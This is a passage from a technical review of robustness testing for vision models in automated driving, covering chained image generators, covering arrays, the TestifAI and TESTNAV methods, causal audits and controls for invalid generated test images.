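Training a segmentation model on NeuralSRender's videos instead of CARLA's raised its overlap with the labels on real photographs from 32.4% to 40.8%. The model could improve this much even if the videos were occasionally missing a pedestrian, so, as with the unpaired translators, good results as training data don't show that the output keeps every object in the original scene.

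The wider literature has the same gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the difference between simulated and real driving. Only 61 combined measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The other 174 therefore can't show whether more realistic images came with more realistic driving.

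## Which images a chain of generators can reach

Many chains that run a snow generator and a fog generator one after the other can produce only streets with both snow and fog, not clear streets or streets with just one of the two. A chain has a reachable set, as a single generator has B(x), and the chain's set is often smaller than its list of conditions suggests.

### The reachable set of two generators

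Let G₂ act first and G₁ second, as in the notation of Robey and colleagues. Each generator has its own setting and its own allowed range, so the chain's reachable set is:

B₁₂(x) = { G₁(G₂(x, δ₂), δ₁) : δ₁ ∈ Δ₁, δ₂ ∈ Δ₂ }

Suppose G₂ adds snow and G₁ adds fog. To get fog without snow, the tester needs a snow setting that returns the photograph unchanged. Many simple generators have such a neutral setting, such as zero degrees for a rotation. If either generator has one, the chain can make every image that the other makes alone. Without it, the chain generally misses those images.

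MUNIT, the translator that Robey and colleagues mostly used, always swaps in a style code from the target condition, so a snow translator makes every picture snowy. If a detector fails on a picture that has passed through both a snow translator and a fog translator, the tester can't tell whether the detector would have failed in fog alone. A switch that skips a network completely solves this problem. Having the network reproduce its input works less well because the reproduction is only approximate.

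A later generator can also erase what an earlier one varied. Suppose the first translator sets the brightness to one of 11 levels and the second sets the contrast to one of 11 levels. If the second translator stores brightness in its style code, it discards the brightness of its input, so all 11 inputs look the same at each contrast level. The tester would count 121 combinations but have only 11 different pictures.

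Erasing a difference between images is a fault only when the real condition would have left it visible. Fog with a visibility of 20 metres hides the colour of a car 100 metres away, so a chain that varies the car's colour before adding that fog should produce images in which the colour can't be seen.

To check whether the second generator alters the first factor, a tester can hold δ₁ fixed, vary δ₂ and measure that factor in the finished pictures. For brightness and contrast, the tester can use the simple measures by which Robey and colleagues sort photographs. Brightness is the average pixel value, and contrast is the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. If the first generator sets brightness, and the average hardly moves as that setting goes from lowest to highest, the second generator has removed the first one's effect.

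### One shared setting or two separate ones

Robey and colleagues write their chain with a single setting:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ)

Read literally, this passes the same δ to both generators. If δ ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, separate values for snow and fog give 11 × 11 = 121 settings, while a shared value gives only 11. With a shared value, the chain can add light snow with light fog or heavy snow with heavy fog, but not heavy snow with light fog.

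The test includes all 11 levels of snow and all 11 levels of fog, so counting each factor separately shows full coverage. But it includes only 11 of the 121 possible combinations of snow and fog, or 9%. If a third generator were controlled by the same shared value, the test would cover 11 of 1,331 combinations, less than 1%.

It is harder to say which combinations are missing with learned translators, whose settings have no units. The third of the eight numbers in δ might affect snowflake size in one network and haze colour in the other. Sharing δ would then tie snowflake size to haze colour for no physical reason, and retraining either network could change which features are tied. Separate settings would give the ImageNet chain 16 numbers to vary instead of eight.

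Robey repeats the shared δ in his thesis. It may be shorthand, since the formula alone doesn't show whether the experiments drew one value per image or two. Anyone who wants to reuse the chain should first check the code that Robey and colleagues released. For a new test, drawing δ₁ and δ₂ separately makes all 121 settings available and adds no work per image.

### Order changes the picture

Take a pixel with value 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One generator brightens it by adding 0.3, and another raises contrast by doubling its distance from 0.5. Brightening first gives 0.7, which is 0.2 above 0.5, and doubling that distance gives 0.9. If raising contrast comes first, the pixel starts 0.1 below 0.5, so doubling that distance gives 0.3, and brightening then gives 0.6.

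The two orders reach different values here only because Δ stops at 0.3. With contrast first, the tester could still get 0.9 by adding 0.6 instead. Other differences would remain even with unlimited ranges, because pixel values can't exceed 1. For example, the tester might halve the contrast instead of doubling it, on two neighbouring pixels with values 0.8 and 0.9. Adding 0.3 first pushes both pixels to 1, and halving the contrast then gives 0.75 for both, so the edge between them is lost. Halving the contrast first gives 0.65 and 0.70, which brighten to 0.95 and 1.00, so the edge is still there.

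Physics often determines the order in which generators should run. Light passes through the weather and the lens before it reaches the sensor, and the camera compresses the file last. A chain should therefore add fog first, then lens blur, then sensor noise. If the noise comes before the blur, the blur smooths it into soft blotches that a real sensor wouldn't produce. The thesis gives bad weather combined with the contrast of a camera lens as an example of joint conditions, and in that case the weather generator should run first.

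Sometimes both orders are physically possible but show different things. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, give the example of blurring an image and shrinking it. Shrinking and then blurring shows an object that has moved away from a viewer with blurred eyesight. Blurring and then shrinking shows an object that is itself blurry, perhaps because its edges are damaged, and has moved away. A tester has to decide which of these situations to test.

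When two kinds of weather share the same air, a chain of generators can't add them correctly in either order. In a foggy snowfall, a distant flake has a lot of fog in front of it and a near one has almost none. If the chain adds snow first, the fog generator fades each flake as if it were part of the background, which is too much for near flakes. If it adds fog first, distant flakes look as crisp as near ones. A renderer that simulates snow and fog together would do better.

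### Searching for the most harmful order

The order of the steps also affects how many errors a classifier makes. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) combined changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and adjusted the setting for each by following the gradient of the classifier's loss.

Five changes can run in 120 orders. To search them, Hsiung and colleagues keep a grid of weights, one for each change at each position. They blend the changes according to the weights, follow the gradient to find which weights would raise the loss, and convert the grid into a single order. The table compares this search with a random order for ResNet-50 classifiers:

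| Image set and training | Unchanged images | Random order | Searched order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 95.2% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on combined changes | 82.3% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet, normal training | 76.1% | 31.2% | 20.6% |
| ImageNet, trained on combined changes | 60.0% | 43.5% | 38.9% |

For the normally trained classifiers, searching for an order instead of shuffling at random lowers accuracy by another 10 to 15 points. Some of this drop may come from extra attempts, since a search can try several orders on an image and a random shuffle tries only one. Giving the random method the same number of tries would separate the effect of the extra attempts from the effect of the search itself.

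The search selects the order that does the most harm, whether or not a camera could produce it. This suits a defense against an attacker who edits images, but a test of natural conditions should search only orders that could occur.

Hsiung and colleagues also added the changes one at a time on ImageNet. The normally trained classifier's accuracy was 50.9% with hue alone, then fell to 45.8% when they added saturation, 33.4% when they added rotation, 25.8% with brightness and 21.1% with contrast. If every change has a neutral setting, each reachable set contains the previous one, so the true worst-case accuracy can't rise as changes are added. The falling accuracy shows that the larger sets contain harder images, but it isn't evidence that the factors interact.

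### Training on two shifts at once

Robey and colleagues built their chains to train classifiers for conditions that occur together. They trained two translators separately, each on unlabelled images of one shift, for example from dark to bright and from low to high contrast. In this example, the classifier's labelled training images were dark or had low contrast, and its test images had both high brightness and high contrast.

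They compared normal training with training that adds three randomly chosen outputs of the chain for each image:

| Images | First shift | Second shift | Normal training | Training with the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Brightness, low to high | Contrast, low to high | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| House numbers | Brightness, low to high | Contrast, high to low | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet | Brightness, low to high | Snow, none to some | 53.3% | 58.3% |
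| ImageNet | Brightness, low to high | Fog, none to some | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet | Contrast, high to low | Fog, none to some | 8.4% | 23.2% |

The chain helped in all five cases. The largest gain was on bright, low-contrast house numbers, where accuracy with normal training was little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. In a related house-number experiment in the thesis, where the training photographs were both dark and low in contrast, Robey reports an improvement of nearly 25%.

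The experiment does not compare the chain with either translator alone, or with a mixture in which some training images pass through one translator and some through the other. Any of these alternatives might have given much of the gain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training with the chain beats training without any translator, but weaker evidence that chaining was necessary.

It is even weaker evidence about test coverage, because the chain made none of the test images. For house numbers, Robey and colleagues selected real photographs by their brightness and contrast. For ImageNet, they ran pairs of ImageNet-C's programs, using the mildest severity for the three pairs in the table. This is a sound way to evaluate training, since the joint conditions in the test images come from an independent source. But a classifier can learn something useful from a chain that covers only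 a small part of the joint conditions. A shared δ that reached only 9% of the pairs might still have raised every score in the table.

A tester could check coverage directly with the ImageNet pairs, because each test image has an undamaged original. The tester would run the original through the chain, search over δ₁ and δ₂ for the output closest to the damaged version, and record the remaining distance. A large distance for many images would mean that the chain can't reach those conditions, even if it works well for training.

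### Up to six changes on one image

Mason and colleagues tested longer combinations, using short programs instead of learned translators. They trained classifiers on unchanged images and on six separate alterations: lower contrast, blur, random noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. They then tested the classifiers on 160 combinations that were absent from training:

| Alterations per image | Possible orders of all selections | Combinations tested |
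|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 | 40 |
| 4 | 360 | 30 |
| 5 | 720 | 30 |
| 6 | 720 | 30 |

The test includes all 57 combinations of two or more of the six alterations. Counting different orders separately gives 1,950 sequences, of which the test covers 8%. Each alteration has a fixed strength, and a test that also varied strength would need a far larger sample.

On handwritten characters, small object photographs and faces, accuracy on images with one alteration was close to accuracy on unchanged images, and it fell as the number of alterations rose. Normally trained classifiers did far better than guessing on images with two alterations and fairly well on those with three, but they rarely beat guessing on those with five or six.

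The results for pairs are the most useful for robustness testing. With five or six alterations, people may not recognise the image either, and the study has no human scores for comparison. But some pairs, such as inverting the colours and turning the image, are reversible and keep all the information. Classifiers with normal training were less accurate on every pair than on unchanged images, even though they had trained on both alterations separately. So learning to handle each alteration alone doesn't guarantee that a classifier can handle the two together, and hidden or destroyed content can't explain the drop for the reversible pairs. Inverted colours and swirls are not natural conditions, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how classifiers would handle fog or snow.

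Mason and colleagues gave a network a separate module for each alteration and trained each module to undo that alteration's effect on the network's internal features. In the main comparison, this approach did better than normal training on nearly every group of combinations. However, someone has to specify which alterations each test image contains, and that information isn't available for images from a car's camera. Results also varied a lot between training runs, mainly because the method placed the modules at different points in the network.

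### When the second network gets unfamiliar pictures

A neural network is reliable only on inputs like those it trained on, whereas a program that adds 0.3 to every pixel works on any image. In a chain, the network's input is another generator's output, which may not resemble its training images. For example, a fog translator trained on clear and foggy streets without snow might remove falling flakes as noise, or turn snow on a roof into a patch of pale sky.

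Mason and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a separate network to remove each alteration and chained the networks to remove combinations. The network for blur had trained on blurred images, but in the chain it might receive one that was blurred, noisy and rotated. The chains did relatively poorly on two or three alterations, largely because the result depended on the order of the networks. On larger combinations they often did better than the other methods, so unfamiliar input doesn't always make a chain perform badly.

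In the thesis, Robey trained a network to change the background of handwritten digits from blue to red, then used it on pictures of clothes and handwritten letters. It changed the background as intended but lost some detail and added artefacts. Training with these pictures still raised accuracy on red backgrounds from 69.3% to as much as 81.4% for clothes and from 63.5% to 86.1% for letters. As with the translated images described earlier, this improvement doesn't make the pictures fair test cases.

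One precaution is to train the second translator on outputs of the first as well as on photographs. Another is to put neural networks early in the chain and simple programs late. This matches the physical order, because lens blur, sensor noise and compression come last, and simple programs can simulate all three adequately. It doesn't help when two changes to the scene itself, such as snow and darkness, both need a neural network.

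### Drift over repeated edits

Each pass through a neural editor makes small changes the tester didn't ask for, even when every input looks like an ordinary photograph. The 2025 paper *Multi-turn Consistent Image Editing* isolates this effect by using editors to reproduce a picture repeatedly. Most of the flow-based methods that first convert a picture back to noise had clearly altered its content by the fourth reconstruction.

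Instruction editors seem to last longer, but they drift too. *MTEdit* (2026) made eight successive edits in each of 5,000 cases and scored the image quality after every edit. The methods scored about the same after the first edit, but after the eighth, Seedream 5.0 Lite scored 3.51, Nano Banana 2 scored 3.70 and GPT Image 2 scored 3.83. The paper's own alternative to step-by-step editing stayed between 4.27 and 4.30. *ACEdit* (2026) uses 252 sequences of ten edits, on the grounds that existing benchmarks, with three to five edits, are too short for drift to build up.

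*Banana100* (2026) tested much longer chains, with up to 100 successive edits by Nano Banana Pro. The researchers generated 28,000 images from 13 starting pictures. Flaws too faint to notice after one edit grew into static, a green tint or scattered dots, including in areas that no instruction had mentioned. Only 2 of 23 automatic quality measures consistently detected the damage, so a filter based on one of the other 21 could let badly degraded test images through.

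Comparing each picture with the previous one can also miss the problem. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes areas outside the requested edits drifting towards the texture the editor tends to produce, even though each edit looks realistic. A common similarity score for these areas rose over successive edits while the picture moved further from the original. Each picture should therefore always be compared with the first photograph.

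Researchers don't agree on what causes the drift. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes it to a gradual loss of fine detail, but the paper's own fix corrects the coarse content of the compressed representation the editor works on.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how drift could grow. Suppose each edit adds an unwanted change of size at most e, and multiplies any difference already present by at most L. After k edits, the total unwanted change is at most:

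e · (1 + L + L² + ... + Lᵏ⁻¹)

After eight edits, the limit is 8e with L = 1, about 16.5e with L = 1.2, and about 4.2e with L = 0.8. After two edits, the limits are close together, at 2e, 2.2e and 1.8e. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) derives a bound on drift from the same assumption about L and uses it to explain why strong edits often make long sequences collapse.

A low L also shrinks differences we want to keep. If the first edit adds light or heavy snow and L = 0.8, seven more edits would shrink the difference between the two to at most 21% of its original size. The editor would look stable partly because it was erasing the difference in snow.

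Most chains for robustness tests have two or three steps, and the measured damage from instruction editors is small at that length. The damage still matters when comparing factors, because a test of snow and fog together passes each picture through an editor twice, while a test of snow alone does so once. If accuracy on the combination is lower than the separate results predict, the extra pass could be the reason, and the tester could mistake its damage for an interaction between snow and fog.

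A useful control would put every image through two edits. The tester can replace the fog edit with an instruction to return the picture unchanged for the snow-only images, and replace the snow edit the same way for the fog-only images. The tester could also ask for snow and fog in a single instruction, which avoids the second pass but gives up separate control of δ₁ and δ₂.

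## Testing combinations on a limited budget

A tester who can add snow, fog, darkness and motion blur to a photograph, each at six levels from 0 (none) to 5 (severe), has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible settings. If the order of the changes matters too, a setting that uses k of them can be applied in k! ways, and the total rises to 18,321. At 15 seconds an image, the time 3DB needed for a complex environment, rendering 1,000 scenes at all 1,296 settings would take one processor 225 days. Most testers can run only a small part of this grid.

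### Covering every pair of levels

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many options. A common answer is to cover every pair of levels instead of every setting. A test suite has full 2-way coverage if, for any two factors, each combination of their levels appears in at least one test. Full 3-way coverage requires the same for any three factors. A covering array is a table of tests that achieves this, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. Here is one for three factors that are either on or off:

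| Test | Snow | Fog | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, so four tests cover every pair of settings, while the full grid has eight. None of the four tests has all three factors on.

Four factors form six pairs, and with six levels per factor, each pair has 36 combinations of levels. The suite therefore has to cover 216 combinations. Each test covers six of them, one per pair of factors, so the suite needs at least 36 tests.

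A suite of exactly 36 tests would have to contain every pair exactly once. This is equivalent to an 18th-century puzzle of Euler's, which asks for 36 officers, one of each of six ranks from each of six regiments, to stand in a square so that every row and column contains every rank and every regiment. An officer's row, column, rank and regiment correspond to the four factors. Gaston Tarry proved around 1900 that no such arrangement exists, so the suite needs at least 37 tests. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists 37 as the exact minimum. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives the same number, and 39 for five factors.

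| What the suite covers | Fewest tests | Share of the 1,296 settings | Rendering time for 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every level of each factor | 6 | 0.5% | 1 day |
| Every pair of levels | 37 | 2.9% | 6 days |
| Every triple of levels | 216 | 16.7% | 38 days |
| Every setting | 1,296 | 100% | 225 days |

A chain that passes one shared setting to all its generators achieves only the first row.

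The number of tests needed to cover every pair of factor levels grows slowly as factors are added. Ten factors with six levels each have more than 60 million combinations, but Colbourn and colleagues put the smallest pair-covering suite at between 41 and 51 tests. The exact minimum is generally unknown, according to NIST, the US standards institute, but a few extra tests rarely matter in practice.

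A pair-covering suite would have included the zoom and background at which 3DB's orange failed, provided both were on the tester's lists. Finding the cause of a failure is harder than in ordinary software, where a faulty pair of options may crash the program every time. In a vision model, a pair lowers accuracy by some amount, and the suite tests most pairs only once, with the other two factors at whatever levels the array gives them. Roughly half of the 37 tests have all four factors active. If accuracy collapses in one of them, heavy blur may have caused what looks like an interaction between snow and fog. The tester can find out by switching off one factor at a time and rerunning the test.

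### Predicting the rest from single and paired tests

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs every setting with at most two active factors and predicts the others. With three factors at six levels each, it runs 91 settings and predicts 125. With four factors, it runs 171 and predicts 1,125. Each paired test keeps the remaining factors at 0, so it measures the joint effect of two factors without interference from a third.

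The predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups settings by conditions such as whether blur is above 2, then returns the model's accuracy on the training examples in the same group. The forest takes only the factor levels as input, not the images. To save more time, the software runs the images in batches of 100 and ends a test early once accuracy has stabilized.

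The researchers tried this on five tasks and checked the predictions by running the full grid. These are the results with three factors, where an inference is one run of the model on one input:

| Task | Accuracy on unchanged inputs | Factors | Inferences saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | Brightness, zoom, motion blur | 73% |
| Small object photographs | 94.7% | Noise, brightness, compression | 62% |
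| Driving photographs | 82.2% | Shift, scale, contrast | 73% |
| German road signs | 97.6% | Darkening, video errors, blur | 83% |
| Pairs of written questions | 91.2% | Synonyms, typos, contractions | 58% |

Skipping 125 of the 216 settings accounts for 58% in every row, and any further saving comes from stopping early.

Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7%, which is the error in average accuracy over a group of settings, usually including some that the software has already run. Predictions for single settings were less accurate. Over 90% of the 216 were within 10 points of the true accuracy, but the forest had trained on 91 of them. If all the larger errors fell among the 125 new settings, up to 17% of the new predictions could be wrong by more than 10 points. In the hardest region, where all three factors were at level 3 or above and every setting was new, the predicted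 average was off by as much as 10.9 points.

Testing factors singly and in pairs seems to be a good choice. With both three and four factors, it gave better predictions than testing the same number of settings picked at random.

A forest can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one in its training data, because its trees only average measured results. If the worst pair of factors leaves accuracy at 30% and a third factor would lower it to 10%, the forest still predicts at least 30%. Accuracy in these experiments generally fell as more factors were active, so the forest probably overestimates accuracy in the worst settings. Adding some three-factor tests improved the predictions for four factors, and Arif and colleagues recommend this to testers who suspect that three factors interact.

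### Multiplying accuracies

TestifAI also has a shortcut for factors that act independently. It multiplies the accuracies measured with each factor alone and compares the product with the accuracy measured for the pair. If the two agree within sampling error, it treats the factors as independent and predicts accuracy on larger combinations by multiplying.

The rule omits the model's accuracy on unchanged images. Suppose that accuracy is 0.95, and that it falls to 0.855 with snow and 0.76 with blur. TestifAI's rule predicts, for both together:

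0.855 × 0.76 = 0.65

But the model already gets 5% of the unchanged images wrong, and multiplying counts those errors twice. Snow leaves 0.855/0.95, or 90%, of the original accuracy, and blur leaves 80%. The corrected prediction is:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684

The mistake is easiest to see with harmless changes. The driving model scores 82.2% on unchanged photographs. If two changes each had no effect on that score, the rule would still predict 67.6% for the two combined, and 55.5% for three such changes.

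With 10,000 test images, sampling error at an accuracy of 0.65 is about half a percentage point, so a gap of 3.4 points would look like strong evidence that two factors interact when they don't. A pair that does interact and lowers accuracy to 0.65 would look independent. *LIBERO-Plus* avoids this problem because it multiplies shares of the original success rate. TestifAI's published error figures aren't affected either, since they come from the forest, which is trained on the measured pairs.

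Even the corrected product assumes that the two factors cause errors independently. Often the same images are hard in both conditions, perhaps because the sign is small. If every image that fails in snow also fails in blur, and the combination causes no new failures, accuracy stays at 0.76 instead of falling to 0.684. To distinguish this overlap from a real interaction, the tester has to record which images fail, as well as how many. The paper also doesn't report how much better the forest is than the corrected product, which would be useful to know.

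### Searching for large losses on similar images

*TESTNAV*, a later paper by Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), searches for settings that greatly reduce accuracy while keeping the images close to the originals. These two aims conflict, so there is usually no single best setting. The search looks for the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on one aim without doing worse on the other. For example, a setting that lowers accuracy by 30 points at a similarity of 0.8 rules out one that lowers it by 25 points at 0.7, but not one that lowers it by 50 points at 0.5.

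TESTNAV starts with 110 random settings, then repeatedly combines and slightly alters the best ones. It keeps the results nearest the front and favours settings that differ from the others in loss or similarity. The image experiment used 10,000 small photographs and four filters: speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation. The researchers also ran all 1,296 settings to find the true front, which contained 27 of them.

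They measured similarity in two ways. Structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and patterns at the same position in both images. KID compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two whole sets of images. The scores below show how early each search found the settings on the front (higher is better):

| Search method | Structural similarity | KID |
|---|---|---|
| TESTNAV | 0.70 | 0.69 |
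| Moving to the best neighbouring setting | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Evolutionary search with one combined score | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.50 |

TESTNAV was clearly better on the image task, but a simpler method beat it in five of six comparisons on the three text and programming tasks. The researchers tuned TESTNAV on the same four tasks, which gives it some advantage.

Finding the whole front required testing between 36% and 89% of the grid, or 464 to 1,157 settings, though this was up to 2.15 times faster than the other methods that found it all. A tester who needs only a few examples could stop much sooner. A version that searched only for similar images, without using the model's errors, came within 0.085 of TESTNAV's scores. This suggests that many settings on the front are mild and do little harm.

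The similarity measure also changes which settings count as best. Under structural similarity, six of the 27 best settings had three or four active factors, compared with 16 under KID.

### Similar pixels and similar scenes

TESTNAV's four filters leave every object in place, so it makes sense to compare the same position in two images. This comparison becomes misleading when the camera moves. If a fence has alternating black and white bars, each four pixels wide, a four-pixel shift across the bars swaps their colors. Structural similarity then falls from 1 to nearly −1, although the fence is as easy to see as before. A search that rewarded similarity would avoid most new viewpoints, including those that are common in driving.

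Average similarity can be misleading for weather changes. Realistic snow changes most of the picture, so the search would favor images with only a light dusting. Fog can hide a distant pedestrian and hardly change the average. KID doesn't depend on position, but it still compares the changed images with clear ones, so even a set of real snowy photographs would score badly.

Users of TESTNAV can replace the similarity measure. For weather, a better measure would be distance from real photographs of that weather, as in Ruck and colleagues' comparison of image editors. With a renderer, testers could use how much of each object is visible and how much it contrasts with the background, since both are easy to compute from the scene file.

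### Causal audits of factors that affect each other

A grid varies each factor independently, but a camera's settings link them. In poor light, a camera may keep its shutter open for longer, which blurs moving objects. It may also widen its aperture, which puts more of the scene out of focus, or raise its ISO (the sensitivity setting), which makes noise more visible. In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, Drenkow, Paul and colleagues estimate the effect of each factor from images in which several have changed together.

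Suppose half of a collection's photographs are from the day and half from the night. The camera uses low ISO for 90% of the day photographs and high ISO for 90% of the night ones. A classifier has these accuracies:

| | Low ISO | High ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 85% |
| Night | 70% | 65% |

Raising the ISO lowers the model's score by five points both by day and at night. But comparing all low-ISO photographs with all high-ISO ones gives scores of 88% and 67%, a difference of 21 points, because most of the high-ISO photographs are dark. To remove the effect of darkness, the audit compares the two ISO levels separately by day and by night, then averages the two differences.

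For more complicated cases, the tester draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each factor to those it influences. The graph determines which other factors the calculation has to hold fixed. The result is the average causal effect of changing a factor V from level a to level b:

effect = E[M | do(V = b)] − E[M | do(V = a)]

M is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average. The term do(V = b) means that V is set to b, regardless of the value the other factors would have given it. Everything that V influences still responds as usual, so the effect of darkness includes the blur and noise that the camera adds in the dark.

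Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated domains, each with five image filters and a random causal graph. They estimated each effect from ordinary images of the domain, then found the true effect by making new images with that factor fixed. For three classifiers, the average error was between 0.8 and 0.9 points. The effects averaged about five points, so the error was small but not negligible.

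The same filter had very different effects in different company. This is how far mild versions of five filters lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50, in points:

| Filter | Alone | Domain 0 | Domain 1 | Domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 10.6 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.7 | not used | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Impulse noise | 29.1 | 7.0 | 12.4 | not used |
| Shot noise | 19.0 | 3.6 | not used | 13.6 |
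| Pixelation | 12.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | not used |

Every filter lowers accuracy less in these domains than it does alone, probably because other filters have already caused some of the errors. An engineer who tested only single filters would therefore overestimate how much accuracy improves when one source of damage is removed and the others remain.

The method also tolerated mistakes in the graph. Leaving out up to four arrows increased the average error by less than half a point, and adding up to four false ones made almost no difference. Missing arrows are worse because without them the calculation may fail to separate two factors, as with ISO and darkness.

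In another experiment, with scenes path-traced in Blender, two models that outline objects had nearly equal average scores (57.8 and 57.5), but the estimated effect of lighting was 12.7 points on one and 3.1 on the other.

In the filter experiments, Drenkow and colleagues simulated damage to real ImageNet photographs. They didn't test the method on naturally degraded photographs because public collections usually lack the camera data it needs. Real collections can also lack whole combinations of conditions. If a camera always raises its ISO at night, there are no low-ISO night photographs for comparison, and the estimate for night depends on the statistical model's extrapolation. A renderer could supply the missing images.

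### From image filters to renderers and editors

TestifAI's image tests and TESTNAV both use filters that take little compute, but the arithmetic of covering arrays applies to any generator that lets the tester set each factor separately. TestifAI also requires that each factor can be switched off completely, because its single and paired tests leave the other factors at 0.

Counting inferences makes sense when running the model takes most of the testing time, but even filters can take longer than the model. For handwritten digits, altering the images took 77 times as long as classifying them. With a path tracer, the number of rendered images is the better measure. At 15 seconds an image, rendering 1,000 scenes at each of TestifAI's 171 settings for four factors would take about 30 days. TestifAI fixes its settings in advance, so a tester can reuse the images for every model, but TESTNAV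 chooses its next settings from one model's errors, so a second model may need many new images.

Renderers can also produce effects that depend on three factors. Low sun causes glare on a wet road only if the camera faces the sun. If level 0 means a dry road, high sun and a camera facing away from the sun, none of TestifAI's paired tests shows the glare, so the forest cannot predict it. A suite that covers every triple would include it but would require 216 tests. A tester who knows the physics could instead add just that one combination.

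The levels are less reliable with neural editors, because "heavy snow" can mean different depths in different streets. If each extra factor also needs another pass through the editor, the forest would learn the effect of the damage from that pass along with the effect of the weather. It could then predict results well on edited images but poorly on real ones, unless every image goes through the same number of passes.

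### Coverage and frequency in use

Testing every combination doesn't show how often a model will fail in use. TestifAI's aggregate score is a plain average over settings, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. In the full grid of four factors, 87% of settings have at least three factors active.

Suppose each factor is present in 10% of the images a car meets, independently of the others. The accuracies below are invented, and for simplicity they depend only on the number of active factors:

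| Active factors | Share of the grid | Share of images in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 29.2% | 85% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 4.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 0.01% | 30% |

The unweighted average over the grid is 43%, but weighting each row by its share of use raises it to 91%. In this example, TestifAI's single and paired tests cover 99.6% of use, so errors in its three- and four-factor predictions would hardly change the weighted average.

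Real conditions aren't independent, however. If snow and darkness each appear in 10% of images, 1% of images would have both if the two were independent, but 5% have both if half of the snowy images are also dark. A tester can take joint frequencies from weather records or driving logs. The causal audits already do something similar, because they average over the other factors as they occur in the domain.

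Sampling by frequency is a poor way to find rare failures. Among 10,000 images drawn at the frequencies in the table, only about one would have all four factors active. A covering suite includes such combinations deliberately, and a single one may matter a great deal if it makes a car miss a pedestrian. The tester can choose settings for coverage and weight the results by frequency afterwards, provided the suite also includes the common settings. Changing the weights requires no new images, so the same results can give separate estimates for Oslo and Madrid.

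## Whether a failure on a generated image is a real failure

Weighting results by how often conditions occur helps only if the recorded failures are real. To check this, testers need a separate control for each possible explanation of a failure. When a detector misses a pedestrian in generated snow, the snow may have caused the miss, which is the kind of failure the tester is looking for. But the generator may have erased the pedestrian, which changes the right answer, or the detector may have reacted to an artefact, such as a faint pattern that the generator adds to every image.

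### Null runs, label checks and matched photographs

A null run measures the effect of artefacts by passing photographs through the generator without requesting any change. With an instruction editor, the tester asks for the picture to be returned unchanged. A translator such as MUNIT can rebuild a clear photograph from its own content and style codes. A renderer has no photograph to start from, so the nearest equivalent is to render ordinary scenes in clear weather and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar photographs.

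Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 40 of 1,000 original photographs, in 90 after the null run and in 200 with generated snow. The generator alone accounts for about 50 of the 160 extra misses, which leaves about 110 for the snow. The tester should also record which photographs fail, because if the detector misses the same pedestrian after the null run, the miss in snow is poor evidence about the effect of snow.

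A null run can't expose artefacts that appear only with the condition, such as snowflakes that repeat in a regular pattern. A tester can check for those by creating the same condition with a different kind of generator. Rendered snow and edited snow are likely to have different artefacts, so a failure on both is more likely to come from the snow.

People have to look at the generated images to find out whether the right answer has changed. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) describes a good design for this, with 364 assessors and two people for each image. The assessors picked the class that the image showed or marked the image as invalid, for example because it was not a handwritten digit. Asking "Is this still an 8?" instead would have suggested the answer.

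The same paper rules out automatic checks that only compare an image with the training data, because they don't test whether the label still applies. If a generator turns a 1 into a perfect 7, the image resembles the training data and passes, even though its label is now wrong. Using a second model to identify the image's content does check the label, but it can also discard real failures, as with the segmentation check that Yin and colleagues used.

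People can estimate the share of recorded failures that involve invalid images by checking a random sample. If 78 of 200 sampled images are invalid, the estimate is 39%, give or take about 7 points.

A failure can pass both controls and still come from generated snow that looks convincing but is wrong, perhaps because it is too even. Checking for this requires real images. Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered scenes in a real room and found 85% agreement, but a snowfall can't be rebuilt. A tester can instead photograph a street in clear weather and again in snow, generate snow on the clear photograph, and compare the model's answers on the two snowy pictures. This works better for signs and lane markings than for pedestrians, because traffic changes between visits.

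### How a few invalid images cause many false alarms

Suppose a tester accepts 1,000 generated images and 6% of them are invalid, roughly the share that got past Baresi and colleagues' road check. If the model fails on all 60 invalid images and on 10% of the 940 valid ones, the test records 154 failures, of which 60 (39%) are false alarms.

The share depends heavily on how good the model is:

| Invalid images | Failure rate on valid images | Recorded failures per 1,000 images | Share that are false alarms |
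|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 30% | 342 | 18% |
| 6% | 10% | 154 | 39% |
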